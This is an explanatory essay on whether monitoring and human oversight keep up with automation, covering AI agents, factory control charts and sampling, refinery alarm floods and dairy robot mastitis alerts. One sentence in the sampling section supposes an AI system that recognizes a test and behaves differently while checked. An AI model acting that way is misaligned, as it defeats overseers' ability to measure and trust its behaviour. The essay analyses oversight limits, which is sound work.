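# Whether monitoring and measurement can keep pace as humans hand control to automated systems

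## What overseeing an automated process involves

Once a machine has taken over a task, the people overseeing it watch how it runs, check its output and step in when something goes wrong. Pilots, nuclear plant operators and factory staff have done this work for decades. With AI, it has spread to hospitals, welfare offices and software companies, and in some places it is now a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

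The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a typical definition of oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS adds that adding a person to the process does not in itself lead to better outcomes. Outcomes depend a lot on what that person can see, how soon they can see it, and what they can do about it, all of which change as machines become faster or more numerous.

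### Five steps on a bottling line

A juice plant that prints "16 fl. oz." on its bottles has to put at least that much in each one, because US labeling law forbids underfilling. Most plants therefore set their filling machines slightly high. If a machine drifts too high, the plant gives juice away, and an overfilled bottle may not seal properly, so the juice can spoil.

*Accurate and Precise Filling Saves on Giveaways* (Wayne Labs, 2025) describes how a modern plant controls the amount that goes into each container. Instruments on the machine record fill weights, flow rates and valve timing, and software compares the readings with the allowed range. When they drift too far outside it, an alarm alerts an operator, who has to work out the cause. A badly calibrated sensor, a worn nozzle, a sticking valve or a change of recipe can all produce the same heavy bottle. The final steps are to repair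 the fault and check that the repair worked. In its simplest form, oversight means measuring a process, comparing the result with what is wanted, noticing a difference, judging its cause and intervening.

Delay at any step is expensive. Some can fillers run at 600 cans a minute or more. At 600 a minute, a machine that overfills by 1% uses an extra 360 cans' worth of drink every hour, and a fault that nobody notices for ten minutes affects 6,000 cans.

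Judging the cause of a problem is harder than it looks. Renee Benson, a packaging engineer whom Labs interviewed, warns against turning the fill volume down when bottles come out heavy, since that can mask a sensor that has gone out of calibration. A plant can install a checkweigher, a scale at the end of the line that weighs finished packages and stops badly underweight ones from shipping. But the engineer Jim Toman told Labs that the scale can only show that a problem exists, not where it is, and that by then the plant may have packed a large quantity of bad product.

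Some of these steps don't need a person. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Newer filling machines adjust their own fill in much the same way. People then oversee the loop itself, checking whether the sensor still reads correctly and whether the setting is still right.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight of AI systems as the same kind of loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the overseers in time and they pick it out and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires a feasible action and someone with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. For example, an operator on the bottling line may understand an alarm but lack permission to stop the machine.

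The oversight loop can also run at several speeds. In one hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a single patient. A system designer looks for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer can also use patient reports to order that retraining.

### Measurement, verification, oversight, control

Measurement records a property of a process or its output as a value, such as 16.1 ounces. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a running process to notice when something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a search for signs of trouble among mostly harmless readings. Such a search can miss a real fault or produce a false alarm, an alert when nothing is wrong.

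Verification establishes whether a particular output is correct and does what people wanted. The checkweigher verifies the quantity in a bottle, but the cap's seal and the allergens listed on the label each need their own check. A bottling plant can list its checks in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that for a long text or a piece of software, there is often no single correct answer to compare with. Anyone who wants to verify such an output must therefore first decide what would count as correct.

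Oversight and control cause more confusion, because policy documents and research papers often use the words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management research and AI policy use the two terms and proposed distinguishing them by timing and level. In their account, control acts before or during operation and belongs to the people and mechanisms that run the system, such as a programmed limit or a shutdown procedure. Oversight either belongs to management and governance or happens after the fact, as an audit does. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs the damage or creates an incentive to avoid the next one. Any oversight meant to prevent harm has to work through some form of control.

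Whether a person oversees a process or is part of its control depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if one treats the two as separate, but is part of how the system controls its output if one treats them as a single system. They leave this choice to management, but say it can affect how people run the system in practice.

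*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead treats control as part of oversight. It defines an actor as having oversight of a process to the extent that the actor understands it and exercises informed control over it. Both papers describe an activity and an ability, and it helps to have a separate word for each. Here, oversight means understanding a process and using that understanding to correct it, and control means the ability to start, constrain, redirect or stop the process.

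People can have some control without much oversight, and vice versa. Someone who has a stop button but no idea when to press it has control in this sense but exercises no oversight. Ofqual's External Advisory Group was in the reverse position in 2020, when the British exams regulator used an algorithm to standardize school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

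Engineers also use "control" more narrowly, to mean regulating a running system so that it reaches a desired outcome despite disturbances. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes this usage. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this narrower sense, while the household controls the thermostat in the broader sense only as long as someone can change the setting or turn it off.

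### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the difference precisely by what happens if the person does nothing: a process with a human in the loop produces no output, while one with a human on the loop produces output unless the person redirects or halts it. One influential scale of automation levels treats the change from one to the other as an ordinary step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.

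The same person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and on the loop for others. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before each lane change, which puts the human in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route unless the human overrides it, so the human is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but if the human can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, Baum and Laux count that as on-the-loop influence too. They also count periodic review, in which someone reads the logs each day or week and can change later decisions, though not the ones already recorded.

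A gate limits output to what the person can approve, so a company that wants more output has to add approvers, hurry them or remove the gate. On the can line, where ten cans go by every second, nobody could approve each one. A switch puts no such limit on output, so production continues at full speed even if the watcher falls behind or goes home, and the output looks the same as it would if someone had watched carefully. Baum and Laux are clear that a person in either position also needs information, capacity and authority to oversee the process effectively.

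People who use AI agents face the choice between gate and switch every day. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task using tools, such as email or accounting software, with little or no approval along the way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, requires a system to reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorizes the expense and files it. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy.

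Users can require approval for each kind of action, but Anthropic concedes that they sometimes tune out the repeated prompts. Its coding product, Claude Code, also has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can interrupt later. According to Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant even more autonomy.

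The person on the loop still has a great deal to read. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, its changes of plan and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

### Demand, capacity and the gap between them

Chan and colleagues offer terms that turn this mismatch into a subtraction. They wrote about AI research and development, where companies increasingly have AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but the terms carry over to any automated process. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much people could supply, counting both their understanding of the process and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is what remains of the need after the oversight that people actually carry out:

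oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Demand for oversight has no natural unit. How much checking a process needs depends on how much risk people accept and what they would give up to reduce it, and they disagree about both. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

Automation can raise both the demand for oversight and the capacity for it. When AI takes over routine coding, researchers have more hours for review, and the AI systems leave extensive logs that make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. The systems also produce more code, experiments and decisions per week, and if progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes. Automation can also lower both. A more capable system may make fewer errors than people do, which lowers demand, and a company that needs fewer researchers may keep fewer who could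 do the reviewing, which lowers capacity.

In a hypothetical software team, ten engineers work a combined 400 hours a week. They spend 300 hours writing 100 changes to the company's program and 100 hours reviewing them, which gives each change the one hour of review it needs. AI agents then take over most of the writing. Instructing the agents takes 100 hours, which leaves 300 for review, and complete logs let the engineers review 1.2 times as much per hour. Review capacity therefore rises from 100 to 360 hours a week, measured at the old pace. But the agents produce 400 changes a week, and because the company now lets them work on its payment system, the average change needs 1.25 hours of review at the old pace, so the total review needed rises from 100 to 500 hours.

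| Hours of review per week, in old hours | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| With agents, freed time goes to review | 500 | 360 | 360 | 140 |
| With agents, freed time goes to new features | 500 | 360 | 120 | 380 |

Capacity more than tripled, but a gap still opened. The same engineers with the same logs could have kept up with 288 changes a week, so the gap was not inevitable. Whether one opens depends on whether capacity or the number of changes grows faster, which is an empirical question for each workplace.

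The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which managers put the 200 freed hours into new features and most of the new capacity never becomes oversight. Chan and colleagues insist on this distinction because an organization may forgo oversight to save money or through negligence. They add that AI companies could use the freed time to make their systems more capable, which might raise the demand for oversight again. They also propose metrics for these quantities, but the Singapore AI Safety Institute says even basic metrics still need to be developed.

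### Two questions and a chain

One question is whether sensors, samples, logs and reviews can keep up as machines do more of the work, and what resources that would take. Another is whether measurement that kept up would be enough to control the process. Answering one question does not answer the other, because measurement is only one step in control.

Each step depends on the others, so the whole process does no better than its weakest step. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple metric where nothing better exists. Suppose a company's reviewers look at 90% of what its AI agents do, find 80% of the faults in that part and correct 30% of the faults they find. If faults occur evenly across the work, the company corrects about 22% of them. Reviewing everything the agents do would raise that figure only to 24%. Correcting 60% of the detected faults, with coverage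 still at 90%, would raise it to 43%.

A company that tracked only its coverage would see 90% or 100% and not detect any of this. Each step therefore needs its own evidence of how well it works as the volume of work grows. The steps are measuring, noticing, judging and intervening, and, over a longer period, keeping people skilled enough to judge.

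## Manufacturing: sampling, control charts and automatic stops

Factories have spent about a century raising output faster than they add inspectors, so they are a good place to see which of these steps scale. Sometimes a machine took over the checking. *The role of measurement in the development of industrial automation* (Carlisle, 2014), a reissued conference paper from 1967, describes mints that made 20 million coins a week and had 20 or more people watching the blanks (plain metal discs) go past on a belt. With 20 inspectors working 40-hour weeks, each had to judge about seven blanks a second. Britain's Scientific Instrument Research Association then built a photoelectric device that checked up to 40 a second, so one device running day and night could have checked all 20 million.

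The device cast an image of each blank onto a photocell divided into four quarters, and rejected the blank if the light never balanced between opposite quarters. This test detects a damaged edge or a wrong diameter, but a blank of the wrong metal would pass if it had the right shape.

Most checks require more than a flash of light. Some take minutes and some destroy the product, so factories also had to work out how much they could learn about a large output from a few measurements.

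### Control charts

The physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in 1924 at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment. Every process varies a little even when nothing is wrong, and the chart provides a rule for deciding when a reading is unusual enough to justify looking for a cause.

Suppose a juice line fills 600 bottles a minute and the plant measures one bottle every 15 minutes. Engineers first take readings over a period when the machine is running well, and estimate the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how far readings typically fall from the mean. If these are 16.09 and 0.02 fluid ounces, the engineers draw a line at the mean and limits three standard deviations to either side, at 16.03 and 16.15. An operator then plots each new reading, leaves the machine alone while the readings stay inside the limits, and looks for a cause when one falls outside. Adjusting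 the machine after every slightly heavy bottle would make the fills vary more, because the operator would be reacting to chance.

If the process is stable and its readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 0.135% of them fall above the upper limit by chance and as many fall below the lower one, so about one reading in 370 raises a false alarm. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute's engineering handbook, explains that there is nothing special about this figure and that managers could choose another, depending on how many needless searches they would accept. The figure also depends on the bell curve. Where inspectors count defects and expect an average of 0.8 per sample, for example, chance alone takes about 0.9% of samples over the upper limit, compared with 0.135% under the bell curve.

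A small fault can last for hours before it triggers an alarm. If the mean fill drops by one standard deviation, to 16.07 ounces, the lower limit is two standard deviations below the new mean, and about 2.3% of readings fall outside the limits. The plant then needs an average of 44 readings to get an alarm, which takes 11 hours, and the line fills nearly 400,000 bottles in that time. After a drop of three standard deviations, an alarm takes an average of two readings, or half an hour.

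The plant can tolerate an eleven-hour wait for the alarm because it overfills its bottles. The original mean was 0.09 ounces, or 4.5 standard deviations, above the 16.00 ounces stated on the label. After the drop, about 230 bottles in a million are underfilled, so the plant ships roughly 90 bad ones before the alarm. Even a drop of 1.5 standard deviations would leave no more than 1,350 bad bottles per million, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on charts for running processes.

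The chapter also describes a faster chart, the cumulative sum, or cusum. Each reading's distance above the target in standard deviations, minus a half, is added to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative. A second total does the same for readings below the target. The chart raises an alarm when either total passes 5. In the chapter's simulated example, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The cusum raises an alarm five readings later, although none of the eight readings after the rise falls outside the ordinary limits.

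| Average number of readings until an alarm | No shift (false alarm) | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Limits at 4 standard deviations | 15,800 | 741 | 6.3 |
| Cusum | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

Widening the limits to four standard deviations nearly eliminates false alarms, but the small shift on the bottling line would then go unnoticed for more than a week. The cusum does better on both counts with the same measurements, because it also uses earlier readings. It is a little slower to catch large shifts, so plants often run both charts.

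The numbers in the table don't depend on how many bottles the line fills. If the plant doubled its speed to 1,200 bottles a minute, measuring one bottle every 15 minutes would still detect the shift in 11 hours. This is the main reason output could grow so much faster than checking. But twice as many bottles would go out in those 11 hours, so a plant that wanted to keep the number affected from rising would have to measure twice as often.

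False alarms grow in proportion to the number of charts. A plant with 1,000 charts, each read once an hour, gets about 2.7 false alarms an hour, or 65 a day, even when nothing is wrong.

A process can also change without triggering an alarm. NIST gives the example of 30 points that all lie within the limits, but with the first 25 above the center line and the last five below it, so something has evidently changed. Engineers have added rules to catch such patterns, such as treating a long run of points on one side of the line as an alarm, but each extra rule causes more false alarms.

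### Acceptance sampling and rare failures

A control chart follows a process while it runs. Acceptance sampling is used for a simpler decision, whether a buyer should accept a finished shipment. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces the method to the statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, and to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have used up the supply, but skipping tests altogether risked failures in battle. Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each lot and accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the result.

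A buyer might test 80 items from a lot and accept the lot if no more than two are defective. A lot with 1% defective items passes about 95% of the time, one with 5% passes 23% of the time, and one with 10% passes only 1% of the time. These chances are nearly the same for a lot of 10,000 as for a lot of a million, so the buyer of the larger lot gets about the same protection while testing a far smaller share of it.

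The sampling plan is a rather coarse filter. NIST stresses that its purpose is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate the lot's quality, and a single plan tests only the short run. Dodge, writing in 1942, wanted buyers to inspect important characteristics more heavily and to inspect less when a producer's quality was good, which gave producers a reason to control their own processes. Much of the benefit would then come from what producers do before inspection.

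Sampling works much less well for rare failures. Suppose an inspector tests *n* items and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so the inspector can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples larger than about 30. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

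The rule requires equally large samples in a factory. After 300 items without a defect, an inspector can put the defect rate below 1%. Putting it below one in a million takes three million items without a defect. At ten seconds per item, inspecting them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. If the inspector found one defect, the required sample would rise to about 4.7 million.

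Factories usually get around this by measuring how close each item comes to failing instead of waiting for failures. The engineers on the juice line can calculate from the mean and standard deviation that about 3.4 bottles in a million fall below 16 ounces, without having to find an underfilled bottle. A few hundred readings are enough for a rough estimate if fill levels still follow the bell curve that far from the mean, where the engineers have no readings.

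They can also look for a cheaper measurement to make on every item. Carlisle describes makers of engine fans who used to check spot welds by breaking open a sample of fans, which wasted fans and still let some bad welds through. Researchers then noticed that the welding electrodes move apart very slightly as the metal melts and come back together afterwards, following a particular curve when the weld is good. An attachment to the welding machine could therefore check each weld as it formed, without destroying the fan.

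### Machines that stop themselves

With a chart or a sample, someone still has to act on the result. In 1924 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the carmaker Toyota, brought out an automatic loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Workers no longer had to watch each loom for breaks, so one worker could look after dozens. Toyota calls the principle *jidoka*, often translated as "automation with a human touch". The machine detects the fault and stops, and a person works out the cause.

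Toyota's assembly lines give workers a similar power. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which lights up a signal board called an *andon* and summons a team leader. If the two can't fix it before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops.

A rough calculation shows why this saves so much labor. If a loom stops once every 200 minutes and takes four minutes to restart, thirty looms need 36 minutes of attention an hour. One worker can handle that, with some time to spare for days when several looms stop together. If a batch of weak yarn makes every loom stop once every 20 minutes, the same looms need six workers. With only one worker, most of the looms stand idle and the mill loses production, but it doesn't produce large amounts of flawed cloth.

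That is unusual for an automated process. In Baum and Laux's terms, the worker is on the loop while a loom runs and in the loop once it has stopped, because the loom makes no more cloth until somebody restarts it. When looms stop faster than workers can restart them, the stopped looms stay idle.

A loom's automatic stop only works for faults that the machine can detect. It can stop for a broken thread but not for a wrong shade of dye. If the detector jams, the loom keeps running even when a thread breaks, so somebody has to test the stopping mechanism from time to time by causing a fault on purpose.

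A "lights-out" factory runs for hours or days with nobody on the floor. The robot maker Fanuc has run parts of its production in Japan this way since the early 2000s. Other highly automated plants still have workers on the floor. When a New York Times reporter visited Philips's electric razor plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, in 2012, it had 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many workers as a sister plant in China.

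The people who remain load materials, change worn tools, repair machines and recalibrate gauges. They also decide how much can run unattended. A machinist who comes in after an unstaffed night shift might measure the last part the machine made. If the only likely fault is slow wear on the cutting tool, a good last part means the earlier ones are good too. This reasoning fails for a fault that comes and goes, such as a metal chip that gets caught under a few parts and then falls away.

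Automation also removes checks that nobody had written down. Carlisle points out that people who packed sweets into cartons also looked at the wrappers, and people who packed vials of medicine noticed badly filled ones. A packing machine does not make these checks, so the factory has to buy a separate device to inspect the wrappers or vials. A person who assembles parts by hand will throw away a screw that has no slot, while an automatic assembly machine needs protection from such screws. A factory that automates a job therefore needs more measurement just to keep the oversight it had, and it may not find out what the workers were checking until they have gone.

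### Alarm floods

Oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations can seldom stop as easily as a loom. They run continuously, and a small team in a control room relies on alarms to identify which of thousands of readings need attention. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, says alarms are indispensable because no operator could watch so many parameters, but warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it solves.

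The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. After a disturbance in the plant, flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed this valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made their response less effective. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

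At Milford Haven, the alarms went on for five hours before the explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. The regulator's investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds, which two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on. The plant had enough measurements, apart from the one false reading on the valve, but the operators couldn't pick out the few readings that mattered from the hundreds that followed from them.

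Floods like this happen because alarms aren't independent. The 1,000 charts in the earlier example produce 2.7 false alarms an hour as long as each varies on its own. If a single fault moves 300 of the readings by three standard deviations, about 150 of them raise an alarm at the next reading. Each alarm is correct, because something has changed, but together they give the operator very little help in deciding what to do. An alarm system that seems manageable on an ordinary day can therefore fail when it is needed. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) points out that automation may also have left the operators with little to do until then.

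Engineers responded by setting limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from this guide and international standards. In normal operation, each operator console should get about one alarm every ten minutes, which is about the time an operator needs to assess the situation, act, and see the reading return to normal. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

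At ten minutes per alarm, one operator can deal with six an hour. The 2.7 false alarms from the 1,000 charts would take up almost half of that capacity even with no real faults. The flood limit of ten alarms in ten minutes leaves one minute for each, which is less than the reasoning behind the normal target requires. At Milford Haven, the two operators received 25 alarms a minute.

High alarm rates also do harm during normal operation, when operators learn to disregard alarms. On September 25, 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. That is between two and three every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre would rate this as poor if all the alarms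 went to one console, but it is far below the rate of an alarm flood. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms, at about 12 a minute.

The usual remedy is to have fewer alarms. In a review called rationalization, a team goes through a plant's alarms and asks what each one is for. It often starts with the "bad actors", a small number of alarms that repeatedly go off for no good reason. HSE says every alarm should have a defined response and give operators enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. By that test, a signal that requires no action shouldn't be an alarm, though the plant can still record it. In a practical guide, IChemE (2021) notes that plants now have many more alarms than they used to and often use them for mere notifications.

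Process plants could keep adding sensors cheaply, but the number of alarms a person can act on in an hour stayed about the same. As plants measured more, they therefore had to filter more of the data before it reached the control room, and people have to design and check that filtering.

### When sampling works

Sampling let factories check a shrinking share of a growing output, but only when the process repeated itself and stayed stable. An engineer sets control limits from past readings, and the rule of three assumes that the next items come from the same process as the ones already tested. If the juice plant changes its recipe or replaces a nozzle, it may need new limits, and a thousand good bottles from last month are weak evidence about tomorrow's. A company that samples the work of an AI system has the same problem whenever the developer updates the model or users start asking for something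 new.

Inspectors also need to know what counts as a defect. A mint can specify a coin's diameter and a bottler can specify a volume. Defects in sheet metal were already harder to define in the 1960s. Carlisle wrote that instruments could find marks on tinplate at full production speed without much difficulty, but that the real problem was deciding whether marks of a given type, size and distribution made the sheet unfit for its particular use. Mitchell and colleagues found that there is often no single correct answer for a long report or a piece of software, so two careful inspectors might disagree about whether it is defective. Any defect rate they calculate would then depend partly on who inspected the items.

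Finally, the product must not react to the inspection. A bullet performs the same whether or not it is chosen for testing. A supplier who knows which crates the buyer will open can pack them more carefully, but the buyer can prevent this by choosing crates at random after they arrive. Random selection doesn't help with an AI system that can recognize a test and act differently during one. In that case, 3,000 clean results would put the failure rate below 0.1% only when the system behaves as if someone is checking.

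## Farming: sensor alerts and remote supervision

A cow's milk changes with her age, her feed, the weather and the time since she last calved, so a reading that is normal for one cow can be a sign of illness in another. Dairy farmers traditionally dealt with this by looking at every animal. Before attaching the milking machine, the milker squirts a little milk from each teat and checks it for clots, flakes or a watery look, which are signs of clinical mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder usually caused by infection. Both EU and US rules forbid farmers to sell visibly abnormal milk.

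Milking robots, which went on sale in 1992, removed this routine check. Cows walk into the robot at any hour, usually with nobody present, and the farmer later reads a list of the cows whose measurements look suspicious. *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) calls this "management by exception", since only the cows that need attention get it. This works only if the sick cows are on the list and the farmer goes to look at them.

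### One visit to a milking robot

When a cow enters the stall, the milking robot identifies her by an electronic tag, looks up the position of her teats in a database, cleans them and attaches a cup to each. During milking, it records the amount of milk and its electrical conductivity, often separately for each quarter of the udder. Inflammation makes the udder's blood vessels leakier, which changes the salts in the milk and raises its conductivity. Some robots also measure the milk's color or temperature, or count the body cells in it, which increase when the immune system responds to an infection.

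The software then compares the readings with what is normal for that cow. Bausewein, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Automatic Milking Systems*, tested four brands on farms in Bavaria and described how each makes the comparison. Lely's robots flag conductivity that differs by 20% from the previous milking or the three-day average, among other signs. GEA's flag a 30% difference between quarters of the same udder. Lemmer-Fullwood's flag a quarter that differs by 35% from its ten-day average or goes above a fixed limit.

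A ten-day average works like a control chart for each cow, except that the center line moves with her recent readings. This allows for normal changes over the months, but it can also hide a slow decline in her health. If conductivity rose by 1% a day, it would be 35% higher after a month but never more than about 6% above its average for the previous ten days, so only the fixed limit could catch the rise.

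When a cow's sensor reading crosses a limit, the farm's software adds her to a list of cows that may have an udder problem. The farmer chooses which cows to examine, finds them in the barn, feels their udders, looks at their milk and decides whether to treat them.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Clinical mastitis is common over a year but rare in any one milking, which makes it hard to produce a good list of alerts. Suppose a farm's robots carry out 10,000 milkings, and the cow has clinical mastitis in 10 of them. The software detects 80% of the cases (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the healthy milkings (its specificity). It raises 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, from 1% of the 9,990 healthy milkings, so only about 7% of its alerts are right.

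An international standard for milking robots recommends the two accuracy figures as minimums. Hogeveen and colleagues estimate that the real rate of cases is lower, about 4 in 10,000 milkings. At that rate, only 3% of alerts would be correct.

Robots on working farms are less accurate than the standard recommends. Bausewein and colleagues sent technicians to 114 farms to examine every milking cow, and compared the results with the robots' records for 7,096 of them. The technicians found visibly abnormal milk in 3.4% of these cows. Depending on the brand, the robots had flagged 61% to 78% of the cows with abnormal milk and correctly cleared 79% to 92% of the others. Applying each brand's rates to its own cows gives about 170 true alerts and 910 false alarms, so about 16% of alerts were correct.

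| Per 10,000 milkings or cows | Sick | True alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (milkings) | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Same accuracy, published case rate (milkings) | 4 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Bavarian farms (cows) | 340 | 240 | 1,280 | 16% |

The Bavarian alerts were right more often because far more of the cows were sick. Part of the difference in case rates probably comes from how cases were counted. The technicians looked at every cow and included mild cases that a farmer might never have noticed. A cow that was sick for a week also counted as a case on each of those days.

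One robot milks about 60 cows. If the Bavarian figures held on ten farms with one robot each, the lists would include 14 sick cows and 77 healthy ones, and would omit six sick cows.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how healthy the herd is. Halving the number of infections roughly halves that share, even with the same equipment. In the illustration, specificity would have to be 99.92% for half the alerts to be correct without more missed cases. Farmers can often change the alert limits themselves, but reducing false alarms this way means missing more cases. UW–Madison Extension, the University of Wisconsin's advisory service, suggests accepting more false alarms when the risk of mastitis is high and fewer when milk quality is stable.

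### What farmers do with the list

*Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013), by the veterinary student Klaske Buma, describes how farmers in the north of the Netherlands respond to these lists (an AMS is an automatic milking system). Researchers visited seven farms five times each. On each visit, the farmer explained what they had done about that day's alerts, and the researchers then examined the milk of every cow on the list. Of the 421 alerts, 39 were for cows with clinical mastitis. Another 128 were for cows with subclinical mastitis, in which the udder is inflamed but the milk looks normal, and the other 254 were for cows with neither.

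The farmers had checked only 15 of the 421 alerts. They had found 10 of the 39 clinical cases.

They had chosen those 15 well, since a random choice would have turned up one or two clinical cases instead of ten. They looked for supporting evidence, such as a sharp change in yield, or high conductivity together with clots on the milk filter. They skipped cows that kept reappearing on the list, which made some sense, because 5% of repeated alerts were for clinical mastitis, compared with 13% of new ones. But they made fewer than one check every two days. Checking every new alert and ignoring all the repeated ones would have taken six or seven checks a day and found 30 of the 39 cases.

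Checking every alert would have meant looking at 12 cows a day on each farm. That is far fewer alerts than in the alarm flood at Milford Haven, and the farmers had hours to respond. The problem was how much work each check took relative to the chance of finding anything. Hogeveen and colleagues point out that the farmer has to find the cow in the barn, fetch her and examine her, while a milker in a traditional parlor already has her within reach. At five minutes each, 12 checks would take an hour a day.

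An hour a day matters to farmers who bought a milking robot partly to free up their time. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found mixed evidence on whether these robots make farms more profitable, and concluded that farmers also buy them for flexible hours and a better quality of life. More recently, large farms have turned to robots because they can't find enough workers.

The study covered only seven farms around one village, all with the same brand of robot, so it is weak evidence about dairy farming in general. It also couldn't show how much harm the delays did, because some missed cows may have recovered without treatment and farmers may have found others a few days later. But it suggests caution about health statistics. Farms with robots have reported less clinical mastitis than farms with traditional parlors, and one possible reason is that they miss more cases.

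Farmers can also act on alerts too readily. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* (Pries, Nankemann and colleagues, 2026) reports what followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German farms. The alerts came from smaXtec, a commercial system that uses a sensor in the cow's stomach to record her temperature and movement, and AI software to look for deviations from her normal pattern. Staff examined each cow after the alert and watched her for four more days. Only 40 of the 102 alerts (39%) led to a diagnosis of clinical mastitis, though the researchers had expected about 80%.

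The farms treated 39 of the other 62 cows anyway. Most of them received only anti-inflammatory drugs, which may have been reasonable for a cow with a fever, but seven received antibiotics. Every farm had a way to confirm alerts, such as a quick test of the milk, so the staff weren't relying on the software alone. Even so, alerts can easily lead to unnecessary treatment when acting on them is easier than ruling them out.

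### When the truth arrives late

The treatments also made the alerts harder to evaluate. If a cow gets a drug on the day of the alert and never develops mastitis, either the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. Unlike a bottling plant, which can weigh the same bottle again, a farmer who treats a cow can't find out what would have happened without the treatment. Pries and colleagues think prevention is unlikely to explain their results, because it should have left unusually few severe cases, and they didn't see that. But they had no untreated group for comparison.

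Even without treatment, the score depends on how long researchers wait for disease to appear. On the day of the examination, only 21 of the 102 German alerts (21%) had been right. Four days later the figure was 39%. Hogeveen and colleagues found that researchers had allowed gaps of 0 to 17 days between an alert and the disease, and that detection systems scored better with longer windows. A warning that comes two weeks early may count as a success in a study, but a farmer who checks the cow that afternoon finds her looking healthy and learns to ignore the next alert.

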